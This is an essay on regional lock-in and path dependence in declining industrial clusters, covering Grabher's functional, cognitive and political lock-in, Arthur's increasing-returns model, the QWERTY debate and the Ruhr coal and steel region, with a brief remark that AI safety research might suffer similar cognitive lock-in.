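# Regional and cognitive lock-in in declining industrial and technology clusters, and whether AI safety research risks the same

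## What regional lock-in is and how it is studied

Regional lock-in occurs when a local economy stays with its old industry and cannot easily leave it, even when better options exist. Economic geographers use the term mostly for places that grew rich on coal, steel, textiles or cars and then failed to replace those industries as they shrank. They usually study it in clusters, which are groups of firms and supporting bodies, such as colleges and trade associations, that are located close together and work in one or a few related industries.

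Accounts of why industrial clusters decline list much the same features as accounts of why they succeed. Admirers of a thriving cluster point to its specialised suppliers, trust between its firms, a common purpose and a local government that backs the industry. Gernot Grabher, a geographer who studied the coal and steel district of the Ruhr in western Germany, gave nearly the same list when explaining why old industrial districts failed. He wrote that their early strengths "turned into heavy obstacles to innovation" (quoted in Hassink, 1997, *What distinguishes 'good' from 'bad' industrial agglomerations?*).

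Hassink complained that the theories of the day could not explain this. Researchers had built them from a few success stories, including Silicon Valley, the small-firm districts of the "Third Italy" and Baden-Württemberg in south-west Germany. Nothing in the theories distinguished these places from the Ruhr, or from Route 128, the computer belt outside Boston that never recovered from its crisis of the 1980s. Then, in the early 1990s, Baden-Württemberg ran into severe trouble, and some researchers began to doubt that it had ever fitted the theories. Martin and Sunley (2006), in *Path Dependence and Regional Economic Evolution*, still treated it as an open question why some regional economies get stuck while others reinvent themselves.

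### Why industries cluster

Firms in the same trade gain from being near one another. A toolmaker who loses a job can find another without moving house, and a firm that needs a toolmaker can find one quickly. A supplier of a highly specialized product needs many customers, so it opens where they are. Know-how also spreads faster among people who meet. The economist Paul Krugman, whom Hassink cites, explained the general logic in terms of cost. Each producer prefers a place where demand is large or inputs are easy to get, and those are mostly places that other producers have already chosen. A small accident can therefore start a cluster, which then attracts more firms.

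Clustering also has less obvious benefits. Dealing with a neighbour costs little, so firms in a cluster do less in-house and buy more from each other. Rivalry is stronger because the owners know one another and the local newspaper compares their firms. Yet rivals often pay jointly for a training centre or lobby together for a research institute.

Several of these gains have drawbacks that appear only later. A firm that sells through personal acquaintances may never build a marketing department. A training centre for one trade prepares workers only for that trade. Hassink reports the German researcher Dieter Läpple's view that a local business community can amplify a good development but can also filter out newcomers and outside information.

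### Positive and negative lock-in

The idea of lock-in comes from work on path dependence, in which the outcome of a process depends on the order of earlier events, so early accidents can have lasting effects. Martin and Sunley divide the life of a cluster into two phases, according to Valdaliso, Suárez and colleagues (2025) in *Lock-in, resilience and path development in old industrial regions*. In positive lock-in, each new firm or skilled worker makes the place more attractive to the next, and the industry gains strength. In negative lock-in, structures that developed in the good years have become rigid and hold the economy back. "Lock-in" alone usually means the negative phase. Path dependence need not lead to negative lock-in, and some places are more prone to it than others.

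People inside a cluster can find it hard to see when lock-in turns from positive to negative. In *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020) distinguish between an organisation losing its flexibility and being harmed by that loss. The loss may do no harm for years, until circumstances change and the organisation cannot respond. If clusters work the same way, a cluster's good results are weak evidence that it could still change course.

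Grabher (1993), in *The weakness of strong ties*, divided lock-in in the Ruhr into three forms, and later researchers have largely kept the division.

Functional lock-in is rigidity that comes from close relations between firms. For example, a workshop that has spent thirty years cutting parts to one steelworks' drawings may have no designers or sales staff, because it never needed them. If the steelworks cuts its orders, the workshop has no products of its own to sell to anyone else.

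Cognitive lock-in is rigidity that comes from a shared view of the world, which leads people to misread signs of change. In a town where every slump in living memory ended within two or three years, managers and bankers will probably treat the next fall in orders as another temporary slump and wait for it to end. Their experience makes this a reasonable expectation, and the people they would ask for a second opinion have had the same experience.

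Political lock-in is rigidity that comes from an alliance of industry, unions and government protecting the existing industry. For example, a council that gets most of its tax revenue from one mill sees little point in courting other employers. The mill's owners keep their empty land because a new employer might hire away their best workers, and the unions want to save existing jobs. All three ask the national government for a subsidy, which removes much of the pressure to try anything else.

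The forms of lock-in tend to occur together. Valdaliso and colleagues describe the cognitive and political forms as strongly related, and they draw on Hassink's later work for a list of conditions that favour lock-in. These are that one industry supplies at least 30% of the region's manufacturing jobs, that this industry is capital-intensive and costly to enter or leave, that it consists of a few large firms with influential unions, and that the region's leaders can influence national industrial policy. Coal and steel regions meet nearly all of these conditions, but a district of small furniture makers would meet few of them, so findings from coal and steel regions should be applied to such districts with care.

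### Adaptation and adaptability

Grabher described a trade-off between adaptation and adaptability that underlies all three forms. Adaptation is fitting present conditions better, while adaptability is keeping the capacity to change when conditions do. Boschma (2014), in *Towards an evolutionary perspective on regional resilience*, quotes Grabher's reasoning that as firms adapt, they commit more of their people and money to the existing industry and prefer innovations that fit it. Adaptability depends instead on "unspecific and uncommitted capacities", meaning skills, land or money not yet tied to one use. Grabher called this redundancy.

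Redundancy looks like waste while the market is steady. A steelmaker that spends its whole research budget on steel will probably make better steel than a rival that also employs a few chemists and electronics engineers on side projects. But if demand for steel collapses, the rival can use those projects as a starting point for other products.

Boschma points out that the trade-off also runs the other way, which most writers on the subject leave out. A region with many unconnected industries has plenty of starting points, but each industry may be too small to support good suppliers, and firms may have little to learn from neighbours in different trades. Boschma cites several studies which found that an industry is more likely to disappear from a region if it is unrelated to the others there. Ties between people involve a similar trade-off. A-close knit group coordinates well but hears little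 that is new, while scattered contacts bring in new information but make joint action hard.

In *Resilience, adaptation and adaptability*, Pike, Dawley and Tomaney (2010) use adaptation and adaptability to explain how places respond to rapid change. Boschma cites the paper as an example of a tendency to equate resilience with adaptability. He thinks a resilient region needs adaptability but also has to be good at something now. The proposed solution is a mix of different industries that share skills, so that they support each other now and can still combine in new ways later.

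### Telling lock-in from other causes of decline

A cluster can decline without being locked in, because customers sometimes stop buying its product. Hassink gives the examples of Massachusetts, where the economy suffered when the market for minicomputers shrank and defence spending fell, and of the military aerospace firms of southern California. Even a very flexible cluster loses sales and jobs when demand falls. Lock-in would show in how the cluster responds over the following decade.

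Competition from elsewhere can produce the same pattern. The cutlery makers of Solingen in Germany overtook those of Sheffield in England, and by the 1990s Solingen faced a challenge from Seki in Japan. When a rival's advantage is lower wages, local firms may understand their position well and still have no good way to respond. Closing a plant that cannot cover its costs may then be the right decision, even though it hurts the town.

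Ordinary inertia is harder to separate from lock-in, because it too is a failure to change. Sydow and colleagues distinguish the two by what causes the persistence. Theories of inertia treat slowness to change as a general trait of organisations, since most have habits and many keep features from their founding. Lock-in is the last stage of a process in which each repetition of a choice makes the next more rewarding, until few or no alternatives remain. They consider lock-in the exception among organisations. On their account, a firm can be slow to change without being locked in, so a researcher who claims lock-in has to show that this self-reinforcing process took place.

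The strictest standard comes from Liebowitz and Margolis, two economists who doubted that harmful lock-in is common. Their paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, sorts path dependence by whether anyone could have done better. In the first case, a factory owner chooses a power system that shapes the plant for decades, but foresees the consequences and suffers no harm. In the second, the owner chooses well on the facts available and learns years later that another system would have been better. This is regrettable, but they do not call it inefficient, because nobody could have known. They count path dependence as a real failure only when people did not take a better option that was feasible and knowable, at the time or since. To be feasible, the option must still be better after counting every cost, including the cost of getting everyone to switch together.

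This gives a two-part test for regional lock-in. First, a feasible alternative must have existed that would have left the region better off, even after the costs of retraining workers and clearing land. Second, local ties or beliefs must have delayed its adoption. The second condition makes the lock-in regional, and the geographers' wording already implies the first. *How to unlock regional economies from path dependency?* (Hassink, 2005) describes political lock-ins as "unnecessarily slowing down industrial restructuring", and a delay is unnecessary only if a better alternative was available.

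Researchers disagree about how strict the standard for lock-in should be. Sydow and colleagues see Liebowitz and Margolis as trying to reduce path dependence to a marginal curiosity. Their own definition requires only that a path be potentially inefficient. The choice of standard matters most in political cases. Suppose an alliance of mine owners and unions blocks a change that would benefit the region as a whole. Liebowitz and Margolis, who allow that institutions are sometimes too costly to reform, would say that no feasible alternative existed. Geographers think the alliance itself needs explaining. Their reading seems more useful for regions, provided that the researcher can name the alternative and say who blocked it. Otherwise almost any decline would count as lock-in.

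### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers cannot observe how a region would have developed without its steel lobby, so they use several methods, each suited to a different part of the question.

If every firm in a formal model chooses sensibly and they all still end up in the worse place, the model shows that lock-in can happen without stupidity or conspiracy. It does not show whether this happened in a particular region.

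Historical case studies show how lock-in happened, including who refused to sell land, which forecast managers believed and when a subsidy arrived. Sydow and colleagues report that historical case analysis is the most common method in studies that draw on their theory. The method is prone to selection bias because writers tend to pick regions that declined and then look back for rigidity. They will usually find it, since prosperous regions have plenty of it too. In *The missing link between the theory and empirics of path dependence*, Durand and Vergne (2010) urge a move away from such case studies towards simulations, experiments and careful work on what would have happened otherwise.

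Comparing a region that changed with one that did not helps reduce selection bias. Valdaliso and colleagues compared Asturias and the Basque Country, in northern Spain, which had similar starting points in the early 1970s and then went through the same three economic crises. They used a statistical method that helps separate the effect of a region's mix of industries from other influences on its performance, and then looked at what local leaders did. The match is imperfect, because the Basque government controlled its own taxes while Asturias received steady national subsidies for its coal mines.

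Researchers who compare only two regions can also easily attribute an outcome to the wrong difference between them. Hassink describes a study of Germany that traced Baden-Württemberg's flexible networks of small firms to its old craft traditions, which the Ruhr lacked. But the pattern was reversed in the United States, where Silicon Valley's networks grew up in farming country and the more rigid Route 128 had the long industrial past. Statistics on hundreds of regions help researchers avoid this kind of error and see how general a pattern is, but provide little detail about what happened within any one region.

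Researchers use experiments and simulations to isolate causes. They can give groups the same problem, change only who talks to whom, and see which groups settle too early on a poor answer. But these settings are far removed from real industries, where the stakes are larger and the ties take decades to form.

People have begun to ask whether AI safety research, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, risks the same lock-in. Much of this work takes place in a few cities and organisations, among people who know one another and often share assumptions. Some observers worry that this closeness, which helped the field grow, could make it slow to notice a mistake.

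## Models of path dependence and increasing returns

The standard model of lock-in comes from *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983). According to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it, the paper took six years and 14 rewrites to reach a journal. Geographers usually cite the published version of 1989.

Textbook economics mostly assumes diminishing returns. For example, the best dam sites are used first, so each new hydroelectric plant costs more than the last. Many technologies instead have increasing returns. Each new user adds experience that makers build into the next version, so the next user gains more. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had already seen that when firms with increasing returns compete, one of them ends up with the market. He could not work out which one, beyond saying that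 it depended on who got a good start. Arthur approached this problem by modeling buyers' choices one at a time.

### Two options and a queue of buyers

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers enter the market one at a time, as their old machines wear out. They cannot wait, they choose once, and they know exactly what each option is worth to them at that moment. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. An outside observer does not know whose machine will fail next, so to the observer each new buyer is equally likely to lean either way.

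Arthur writes the payoffs in letters. With simple numbers, and with *a* and *b* for the number of earlier buyers of A and B, they look like this:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| A-leaning buyer | 10 + *a* | 6 + *b* |
| B-leaning buyer | 6 + *a* | 10 + *b* |

At first everyone follows their own taste. But if 12 people have bought A and 7 have bought B, the next B-leaning buyer would get 6 + 12 = 18 from A and 10 + 7 = 17 from B, and so buys A. That raises A's lead from 5 to 6, which gives the B-leaning buyer after that even more reason to buy A.

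In general, a B-leaning buyer prefers A when 6 + *a* is greater than 10 + *b*, which means when A leads by more than 4. At a lead of exactly 4, the two options are worth the same, and we can assume that the buyer follows their own taste. The same rule applies to B with the letters swapped. Once either option leads by more than 4, every buyer picks it, and the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical note, shows that the threshold is the gap between a buyer's two starting payoffs divided by what each earlier adopter adds. If each earlier adopter added only half a point, the threshold would be 8.

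Until someone crosses the threshold, A's lead follows a random walk, rising or falling by one with equal chance at each arrival. If A is level or ahead, five A-leaning buyers in a row will take it past the threshold. If B is ahead, five B-leaning buyers will do the same for B. Either run has a 1 in 32 chance, so each batch of five arrivals ends the contest with at least that probability. The chance that the contest continues through *k* batches is therefore at most (31/32)^*k*, which approaches zero as *k* grows. Some queues never produce a winner, such as one in which the two types strictly alternate, but their combined probability is zero.

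With these numbers, lock-in also comes quickly, after 25 arrivals on average. By 100 arrivals, it has occurred more than 99% of the time. The two options start with equal chances, but a lead of 3 gives A an 80% chance of winning.

Early accidents have lasting effects under increasing returns, but not under constant or diminishing returns. When returns diminish, popularity makes an option less attractive, so buyers turn to the other one whenever the lead gets large, and each ends up with about half the market whatever order the buyers arrive in. Arthur uses a term from physics, "ergodic", for processes in which the effects of early accidents disappear over time.

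Nobody in the model makes a mistake, yet most buyers can end up worse off than if they had all chosen differently. Suppose that all buyers have the same taste, and that A is worth 10 + *a* to each buyer and B is worth 6 + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of previous adopters. B starts worse but improves faster. The first buyer takes A, and so does everyone after. If they had all taken B, each buyer from the fourth onwards would have been better off. A subsidy of just over 4 would have persuaded the first buyer to take B. By the hundredth buyer, the subsidy would have to exceed 103, because A has had 99 adopters and B none.

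Arthur thought the most common real case differed slightly from all of these. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, but when conditions change, too many users and machines depend on it for it to be easily replaced. If the first 30 buyers in the table all lean towards A and everyone after them leans towards B, the newcomers still buy A, because it gives them a return of 36 and B gives 10. This case is the closest to an old industrial region, where the original choice of coal or steel was usually a good one.

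Arthur also warned historians against assuming that a winning technology was better from the start. Under increasing returns, it may have become better because it won. His example is the petrol car, which pulled ahead of the steam car between 1896 and 1898 because of one or two temporarily superior designs. Makers then spent decades improving petrol engines, and steam engines never got the same chance to improve. Similarly, the excellent suppliers in a famous cluster do not show that it was the best site to begin with.

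### Firms choosing where to locate

Arthur (1989; journal version 1990) applied the same reasoning to industrial location, with firms in place of buyers and regions in place of technologies. Firms enter the industry in random order. Each firm prefers some regions to others because of its own needs, but it also gains from having other firms nearby.

The outcome depends on whether the benefits of locating near other firms have a limit. If they keep growing as more firms arrive, without any ceiling, one region gets the whole industry with probability one. Which region wins depends partly on geography and partly on which firms happened to enter first. If the benefits do have a ceiling, some orders of entry still lead to a single winner, but others leave several regions with a share, as if firms gained nothing from locating together.

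To see why, suppose that in the earlier example each firm in a region adds one point for newcomers until there are 20 firms, after which further arrivals add nothing. If A pulls ahead by 5 while B still has 15 firms or fewer, B never recovers. But if both regions reach 16 firms before that happens, neither can attract firms that naturally prefer the other, because A can then offer a B-leaning firm at most 6 + 20 = 26, while B offers at least 10 + 16 = 26.

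A ceiling seems more realistic for most industries, because land and labour get expensive as a place fills up. With a ceiling, some other regions can still attract firms after one cluster takes an early lead. Bottazzi, Fagiolo and Dosi (2003) tested a related model on the locations of Italian firms and found that it matched cluster sizes well, with significant differences between sectors. This is decent evidence for increasing returns in location but weaker evidence for the role of accident, since it does not show that the order of entry decided which towns got the clusters.

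The location model also does little to explain decline, because its firms keep gaining from being near each other. Using it to explain a region in trouble requires showing that the industry stayed after a better use of the place had become available. Economists have disputed whether this kind of persistence occurs, mostly using the typewriter keyboard as their example.

### The QWERTY dispute

The economic historian Paul David made the typewriter keyboard the best-known case of lock-in with two papers in 1985 and 1986. Arthur gives much the same account. Many early typewriters had their keys in alphabetical order. In 1873 the typewriter developer Christopher Sholes found that this made the type bars jam, so he rearranged the letters so that the bars for most words came up from different directions. The Remington sewing-machine factory in New York built about a thousand of these machines.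 Employers bought them, so typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, which gave other employers a reason to buy the same layout. It stayed in use after the jamming problem went away. The Dvorak keyboard appeared in 1932 and was reportedly 35% faster, according to Arthur, but hardly anyone switched.

In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. Much of the case for Dvorak rested on a US Navy study. According to a posting in the online archive Yarchive, one of the study's flaws was that it measured Dvorak typists on their first and last days of training, but averaged QWERTY typists' speeds over the first four days and the last four. The QWERTY typists had presumably improved by the fourth day, so the averaging understated their gain. Earle Strong later ran a more careful test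 for the US government's General Services Administration, in which typists who retrained on Dvorak needed 100 hours to regain their old speed. Strong then gave further training to the Dvorak group and to an equally able QWERTY group, and found no advantage for Dvorak, according to the encyclopedia article *Dvorak keyboard layout*.

Their objection applies beyond keyboards. A seriously inefficient situation is an opportunity for profit, so they expect some entrepreneur to find a way out. Arthur's model has no such person, because it assumes that nobody owns A or B. In a real market, the maker of a better product can sell it cheaply to the first few buyers to build a lead. Liebowitz and Margolis therefore expect harmful lock-in that people could remedy to be very rare.

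David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, replied that critics had changed the subject. David uses path dependence to describe how a process unfolds, and lock-in to mean only that the process has entered a state it cannot leave without a push from outside. That state may be the best available, as good as any other, or one that everybody regrets. On this view, whether the result is wasteful is a separate question that takes more evidence to answer.

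David also thought that their test ruled out nearly every case in advance, because people who knew they would gain even after paying to switch would usually have switched already. But getting out can cost much more than staying out would have, and David wants that difference to count.

A hypothetical steel town could have kept a second industry alive for $10 million in 1955. By 1985, creating one would cost $500 million, and the new industry would be worth only $300 million. Staying with steel is the right decision in 1985, so a test limited to that year would reveal no mistake, even though the town is much poorer than it might have been. Liebowitz and Margolis would also ask whether anyone in 1955 could have foreseen this, which is a fair question but often hard to answer.

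David's other point is that people repair the effects of a bad choice as they appear, so few situations ever look grossly inefficient to the people in them. For example, programmers spent large sums to stop old software from failing in the year 2000. People counted the work as useful investment, though part of it was the deferred cost of an earlier decision about how to store dates. A proper comparison would set the actual history, repairs included, against the counterfactual, meaning the whole course of events that another choice would have started.

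This seems right, but it supports Liebowitz and Margolis as much as David. If the loss from lock-in can be seen only by comparison with a history that never happened, it is extremely difficult to show, and David does not show it for QWERTY. The keyboard is good evidence that a standard can outlive the reason for it, but poor evidence that this does much harm. David advised delaying commitments that are hard to reverse until people know more about the options, and spending money to learn about them, rather than having governments pick winners.

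### From technologies to regions

Grabher's 1993 work on the Ruhr, which distinguished three forms of lock-in, brought these ideas into regional studies. Strambach and Halkier (2013) recount in *Reconceptualizing change* that other researchers soon used the same forms to explain the crisis in Baden-Württemberg. But in 2006 Martin and Sunley complained that geographers were using "path dependence" and "lock-in" without examining economists' ongoing arguments about them.

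Their own main claim was that path dependence depends on place. A QWERTY keyboard is the same everywhere, but the things that keep an industry going in a region are mostly local: workers who learned the trade there, new companies founded by people who left the old ones, and colleges set up to serve both. The feedback is therefore stronger in some regions than in others, and a theory of regional lock-in has to explain why.

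A region also contains several industries, each with its own history. Martin and Sunley used the term "path interdependence" for cases in which these histories reinforce each other. In a port with shipyards and a steelworks, for example, the yards buy the steelworks' plate, and the steelworks helps keep the yards competitive. Only one thing gets locked in in Arthur's model, but both industries do in the port, and the decline of either could cause the other to decline.

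Martin and Sunley also found it too simple to assume, as most researchers had, that new industrial paths emerge at random, like the first few buyers in Arthur's queue. Nor did they think that an outside shock always frees a region from negative lock-in. In David's definition, such a shock is how a system escapes lock-in, and his example is microwave transmission, which undermined the old regulation of American telephones. A region hit by a similar shock can shrink instead.

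Martin (2010), in *Roepke Lecture in Economic Geography—Rethinking Regional Path Dependence*, went further and criticized the standard model itself as restrictive and applicable to few real cases. His main objection was that it relies on equilibrium, a state in which nothing changes unless something disturbs it. In Arthur's queue, for example, buyers keep arriving after the lead passes 4, but the outcome no longer changes. Such a theory explains why things stay the same, and Martin wanted one that also explained how industries change as they continue.

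Martin drew on political science and historical sociology, where researchers had studied how institutions change without collapsing. An institution is a set of rules, and people can change some of them and keep the rest. He argued that industries are similar. A local car industry consists of many firms with different products, skills and customers, so parts of it can change while the whole continues. Three kinds of gradual change follow from this.

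Layering is the addition of new elements to an existing structure, which slowly changes its character. Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, can serve as an example. *Path Dependence* (Oosterlynck, 2012) recounts how foreign companies built car and petrochemical plants in what had been a rural region. Flemish family firms then multiplied around the plants, some as suppliers and others in niches of their own. The region's economy became much more varied without any plant having to close.

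Conversion means turning an existing structure to a new purpose. An example would be a shipbuilding district whose yards switched from building ships to building decks for offshore oil platforms, with the same docks, cranes and welders.

In recombination, people put together resources from different older paths to make something new. Oosterlynck explains the industrial policy that Flanders adopted in the early 1980s this way. The Flemish employers' organisation had grown up as the economic wing of a movement for language rights. Belgium gave its regions powers over industrial policy in 1980, partly because of that movement, and Flanders already had a base of exporting firms. None of these had developed to promote new technology, but together they supported a programme called the Third Industrial Revolution in Flanders.

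With these additions, lock-in becomes one of several possible results of path dependence. Strambach and Halkier use the term "path plasticity" to make a related argument that people can often innovate within an established path by using its institutions in ways nobody had planned.

### The 2012 debate

Three critics answered Martin in the January 2012 issue of the *International Journal of Urban and Regional Research*. Oosterlynck accepted most of the new model but thought it left out politics. Martin had treated competition between firms as the force behind change and dismissed Marxist political economy as too mechanical. Oosterlynck argued that economic crises, the state and organised groups such as unions and employers also decide which paths a region takes.

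The evidence again came from Belgium. In the early 1980s the national government, Flanders and French-speaking Wallonia all planned renewal through new technology, but only Flanders carried it out. Wallonia depended on coal and steel, and lacked the money and political room for anything but a slow rescue. Flanders had growing firms that could take on workers, so it could let weak companies fail. The national employers' federation was organised by industry, and declining industries kept their old influence in it for years, which delayed its support for new ones. Their past size therefore protected them in a specific way that Arthur's model of buyers in a queue cannot represent. The comparison does not prove that politics mattered more than the mix of industries, because Flanders had the advantage in both.

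Jan Drahokoupil objected that Martin should have given proper recognition to "punctuated evolution", in which long stable periods alternate with short bursts of change. Martin had wanted to move away from this model because it attributes change to causes outside the path.

Simandan (2011) questioned Martin's assumptions that a broad model is better than a narrow one and that geographers need a model of change more than a model of continuity. He also warned against applying ideas about institutions to regional economies too quickly. A parliament can amend one clause of a law and leave the rest alone, but no one has that kind of control over a regional economy. Martin had drawn a sharp contrast between paths that settle down and paths that keep moving, and Simandan suggested replacing it with a continuum.

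In his reply, *(Re)Placing Path Dependence* (2011), Martin welcomed the criticism but conceded little. He said that the objections were open to dispute and that none of them damaged his main aim, which was to stop path dependence from being narrowly identified with lock-in. He later changed his position on Oosterlynck's point. In *Making history matter more in evolutionary economic geography*, Martin and Sunley (2022) admit that researchers in their field have written almost nothing about the politics of economic change, and they expect growing interest in combining the field with political economy.

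Simandan's doubt about broad models looks harder to answer. Arthur's model can be tested, because it fails if buyers keep choosing an option that is far behind. A model in which regions may lock in, add layers, convert or recombine fits almost any history unless it also specifies when to expect each outcome. *Path dependence in an evolving system* (2023) has since extended the mathematics of Arthur and David to seven types of path dependence, including lock-in, path plasticity and path creation. This makes the terms more exact but does not show how often each type occurs.

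Studying path dependence requires long records of many regions, and these are scarce. Henning (2019), in *Time should tell (more)*, observes that a field founded on the importance of history has done little consistent work on how regions develop over long periods. Strambach and Halkier report a similar complaint, that researchers have mostly inferred lock-in from a handful of places. In 2022, Martin and Sunley proposed putting more effort into detailed historical case studies.

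## The Ruhr coal and steel complex

Much of what geographers believe about lock-in comes from the Ruhr, a group of 53 towns and cities in western Germany with about 5.1 million inhabitants. For about a century it was one of Europe's main producers of coal, iron and steel, and Grabher worked out his three forms of lock-in by studying its decline. The region has changed a great deal since then. There have been several attempts to move its economy away from coal and steel, and some of them worked.

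### Growth and decline

Before industrialisation, the Ruhr was a district of villages where farmers had dug coal near the surface since the Middle Ages. In the 19th century, deep shafts let companies reach the seams further north. *Analyse des historischen Strukturwandels im Ruhrgebiet (Fallstudie)* (Dahlbeck, Gärtner et al., 2022), a case study for Germany's environment agency, describes how towns grew up around the pits and mining companies built housing for the workers who moved there. The population rose tenfold in about 70 years, to 3.8 million in the 1920s. Ironworks, steelworks and power stations opened nearby and bought much of the coal, so these industries depended on one another.

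In 1951, North Rhine-Westphalia, the state that contains the Ruhr, mined 90% of West Germany's coal and made 80% of its iron and steel, according to the historian Stefan Goch in *Betterment without Airs*. Manual workers made up two-thirds of the Ruhr's labour force, compared with half in the country as a whole. But in the 1950s, production was already growing more slowly in the Ruhr than elsewhere. Companies had rebuilt the old mix of industries after the Second World War, while other regions were catching up with newer ones.

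According to Goch's earlier essay, *Strukturwandel im Ruhrgebiet*, people still generally assumed that coal output would have to keep rising when the crisis began in February 1958. That month, mines put workers on short time for the first time. The Ruhr then had 136 working mines with 488,941 employees. By 1998 it had 13 mines and about 60,000 mining jobs, and the last mine closed in December 2018.

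Dahlbeck and colleagues attribute the crisis to competition. West Germany had removed its import duties on oil, cheap coal was arriving from the United States, and the government had stopped controlling coal prices. Nuclear power later became another competitor. German miners became much more productive, but their wages were high and their coal still cost too much. The figures below, from the same study, cover all German hard coal. The Ruhr produced about 123 million of the 150 million tonnes mined in 1957.

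| Year | Output (million tonnes) | Mines | Sold to power stations (million tonnes) | Sold to German steelworks (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | about 150 | 173 | 18.0 | 30.3 |
| 1970 | 113.7 | 69 | 31.8 | 27.9 |
| 1990 | 71.0 | 27 | 39.3 | 19.8 |
| 2010 | 13.2 | 5 | 10.6 | 3.7 |
| 2015 | 6.4 | 3 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The steel crisis came later, in the 1970s, and was nearly as severe. Steel employment in the Ruhr fell from 132,430 in 1976 to 38,970 in 1998, according to Lauschke's *Krisenstrategien in der Stahlindustrie des Ruhrgebiets*. Companies gave up whole sites where people had made steel since the 19th century, including Oberhausen, Hattingen, Rheinhausen and finally Dortmund. Famous companies such as Hoesch and Mannesmann disappeared, leaving ThyssenKrupp as almost the only steelmaker in the region.

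The Ruhr still has the largest steelworks in western Europe, but the industry continues to shrink. In November 2024 ThyssenKrupp's steel division announced plans to cut or outsource about 11,000 of its 27,000 jobs by 2030. In December 2025 it signed a restructuring agreement with the metalworkers' union, IG Metall.

### Grabher's three mechanisms

Grabher published his account in 1993, after a research project on networks between firms in the Ruhr's coal, iron and steel industry. The project ran from December 1987 to December 1990, according to HCU Hamburg's *Gernot Grabher*, a university profile. His evidence is a case study of one region, and he already knew the results of the decisions he was explaining. The study is valuable because it closely connects the region's ties to particular things that firms failed to do.

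Functional lock-in stemmed from how industry came to the Ruhr. According to the political scientist Gary Herrigel, whose explanation Hassink summarises, the district had no craft workshops to build on, so the founders of the mines and steelworks had to provide inside their own companies what founders elsewhere could buy from neighbours. A few very large companies came to dominate the labour market and left little room for small ones. When the large companies later handed some work to outside suppliers, they kept control of it.

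Steel companies designed parts and suppliers made them to the blueprint. Most suppliers worked this way for one of four groups, Thyssen, Krupp, Mannesmann or Hoesch, and Grabher described the relationship as sometimes feudal. Because suppliers didn't design the parts and got their orders through long-standing contacts in the customer's offices, they spent little on research, marketing or distribution.

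Because these suppliers had no marketing staff, they lost sales and had no routine way to learn about new markets or what other industries wanted. They also had no research staff who could have used this information.

Cognitive lock-in grew out of the same relationships among managers, officials and union leaders, who had dealt with one another for decades. Grabher argued that they developed a common language, then a common view of the world, and stopped taking seriously any interpretation that did not fit it. Few had close contacts outside the region who might have told them something different.

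The most damaging result was that the region's leaders mistook the fall in steel demand in the early 1970s for a short dip in a growing market, when it was the start of a long decline. In Grabher's phrase, the networks had turned from "ties that bind into ties that blind". Steel companies expanded their traditional capacity instead of developing other products, so they entered the worst years with more plant to defend and less money for anything new.

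Political lock-in came from the alliance between the steel and mining companies, the unions and the state government. Grabher compared its consensus to that of the Soviet Union before the reforms of the 1980s. Dahlbeck and colleagues also describe a "consensus culture of the elite", in which these groups settled strategy for coal and steel among themselves. From 1964, an informal coal group with members from every party defended the industry in the state parliament. It gradually broke up and was gone by 2005. Policymakers in the early decades worked on the principles that the Ruhr must be preserved and that no miner should become unemployed.

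The alliance protected coal and steel in two main ways. First, governments subsidised mining for decades, paid for modernisation meant to make it competitive again, and let miners retire early without a large loss of income.

Mining companies also refused to sell their large disused sites to other firms because, as Hassink explains, those firms might have hired away their skilled workers. Councils that depended on taxes from the old industries put little pressure on them to sell. In a district as densely built as the Ruhr, these sites were probably much of the land that a new factory could have used, so a company could keep out competitors for its workers by holding on to its unused land.

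The three mechanisms probably strengthened one another. Subsidies kept up orders from the steelworks, so suppliers had less reason to look for new customers. Suppliers who sold only to steelworks did not bring back information from other industries, which made it easier to keep believing that steel would recover. That belief made subsidies look like temporary support until the recovery came.

### Attempts at renewal

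Dahlbeck and colleagues sort the policies of the following decades by purpose. Preserving policies are meant to stop an industry from shrinking. With reactive policies, policymakers accept that it will shrink and soften the effects on workers. Forward-looking policies help other industries grow before the old one has gone.

The first large programme, from 1966 to 1974, was mostly reactive and aimed at preserving existing industry. Its successor, from 1975 to 1986, focused even more on keeping coal and steel competitive. In the same period, the state government took regional planning away from the Ruhr's association of municipalities. The region was now divided among three administrative districts, none of which had the Ruhr as its main concern.

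Expanding higher education was one forward-looking part of the early effort. Until the Ruhr University Bochum was founded in 1962, the Ruhr had no full university, and most people there had little chance of higher education. The region now has 22 universities and colleges and more than 60 research institutes. Butzin and Flögel (2022) note in *High-Tech Left Behind?* that its student numbers and outside research funding are only average for its population, and that it trails Munich, Hamburg and Berlin. Reaching the average in 60 years is still a considerable change for a coal district that began without a full university.

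The attempt to bring in new large-scale industry went badly. Politicians hoped for a "big solution", meaning a few major employers that could replace coal and steel across the whole region. Dahlbeck and colleagues conclude that individual large plants could not do this. The withheld land probably made it harder to attract companies, though some did come. The carmaker Opel became an important employer in Bochum but later abandoned its factory there, so the city had to find a replacement for Opel too.

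Policymakers' thinking began to change in the mid-1980s. They gave up hoping that modernisation would save coal and steel or that one big solution would replace them, and began to treat the parts of the region separately. From 1987, almost 30 years after the first short-time shifts in the mines, a new programme divided the Ruhr into six areas, each with its own conference of local groups.

*Breaking Out from Lock-In*, a chapter on the region's innovation strategies, dates its escape to this period. Earlier attempts at re-industrialisation had largely failed, while newer efforts in environmental technology, energy and industrial tourism used what people in the region already knew. Steelworks and coking plants, for example, have to deal with dust, waste gas, dirty water and poisoned soil, so they employ people who understand these problems. Those people could sell the same skills to other companies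 and cities once someone was willing to pay.

Public policy supplied some of the demand. The International Building Exhibition Emscher Park, a ten-year programme that began in the late 1980s, aimed to restore the Emscher river, convert old industrial buildings, and build parks and housing. Grabher also credited government programmes that supported a wide range of technologies and were not aimed at coal and steel. In Martin's terms this was conversion, since the region put old skills and buildings to new uses. It is unclear how much this achieved, but according to the chapter it went better than the earlier attempts, which had mostly failed.

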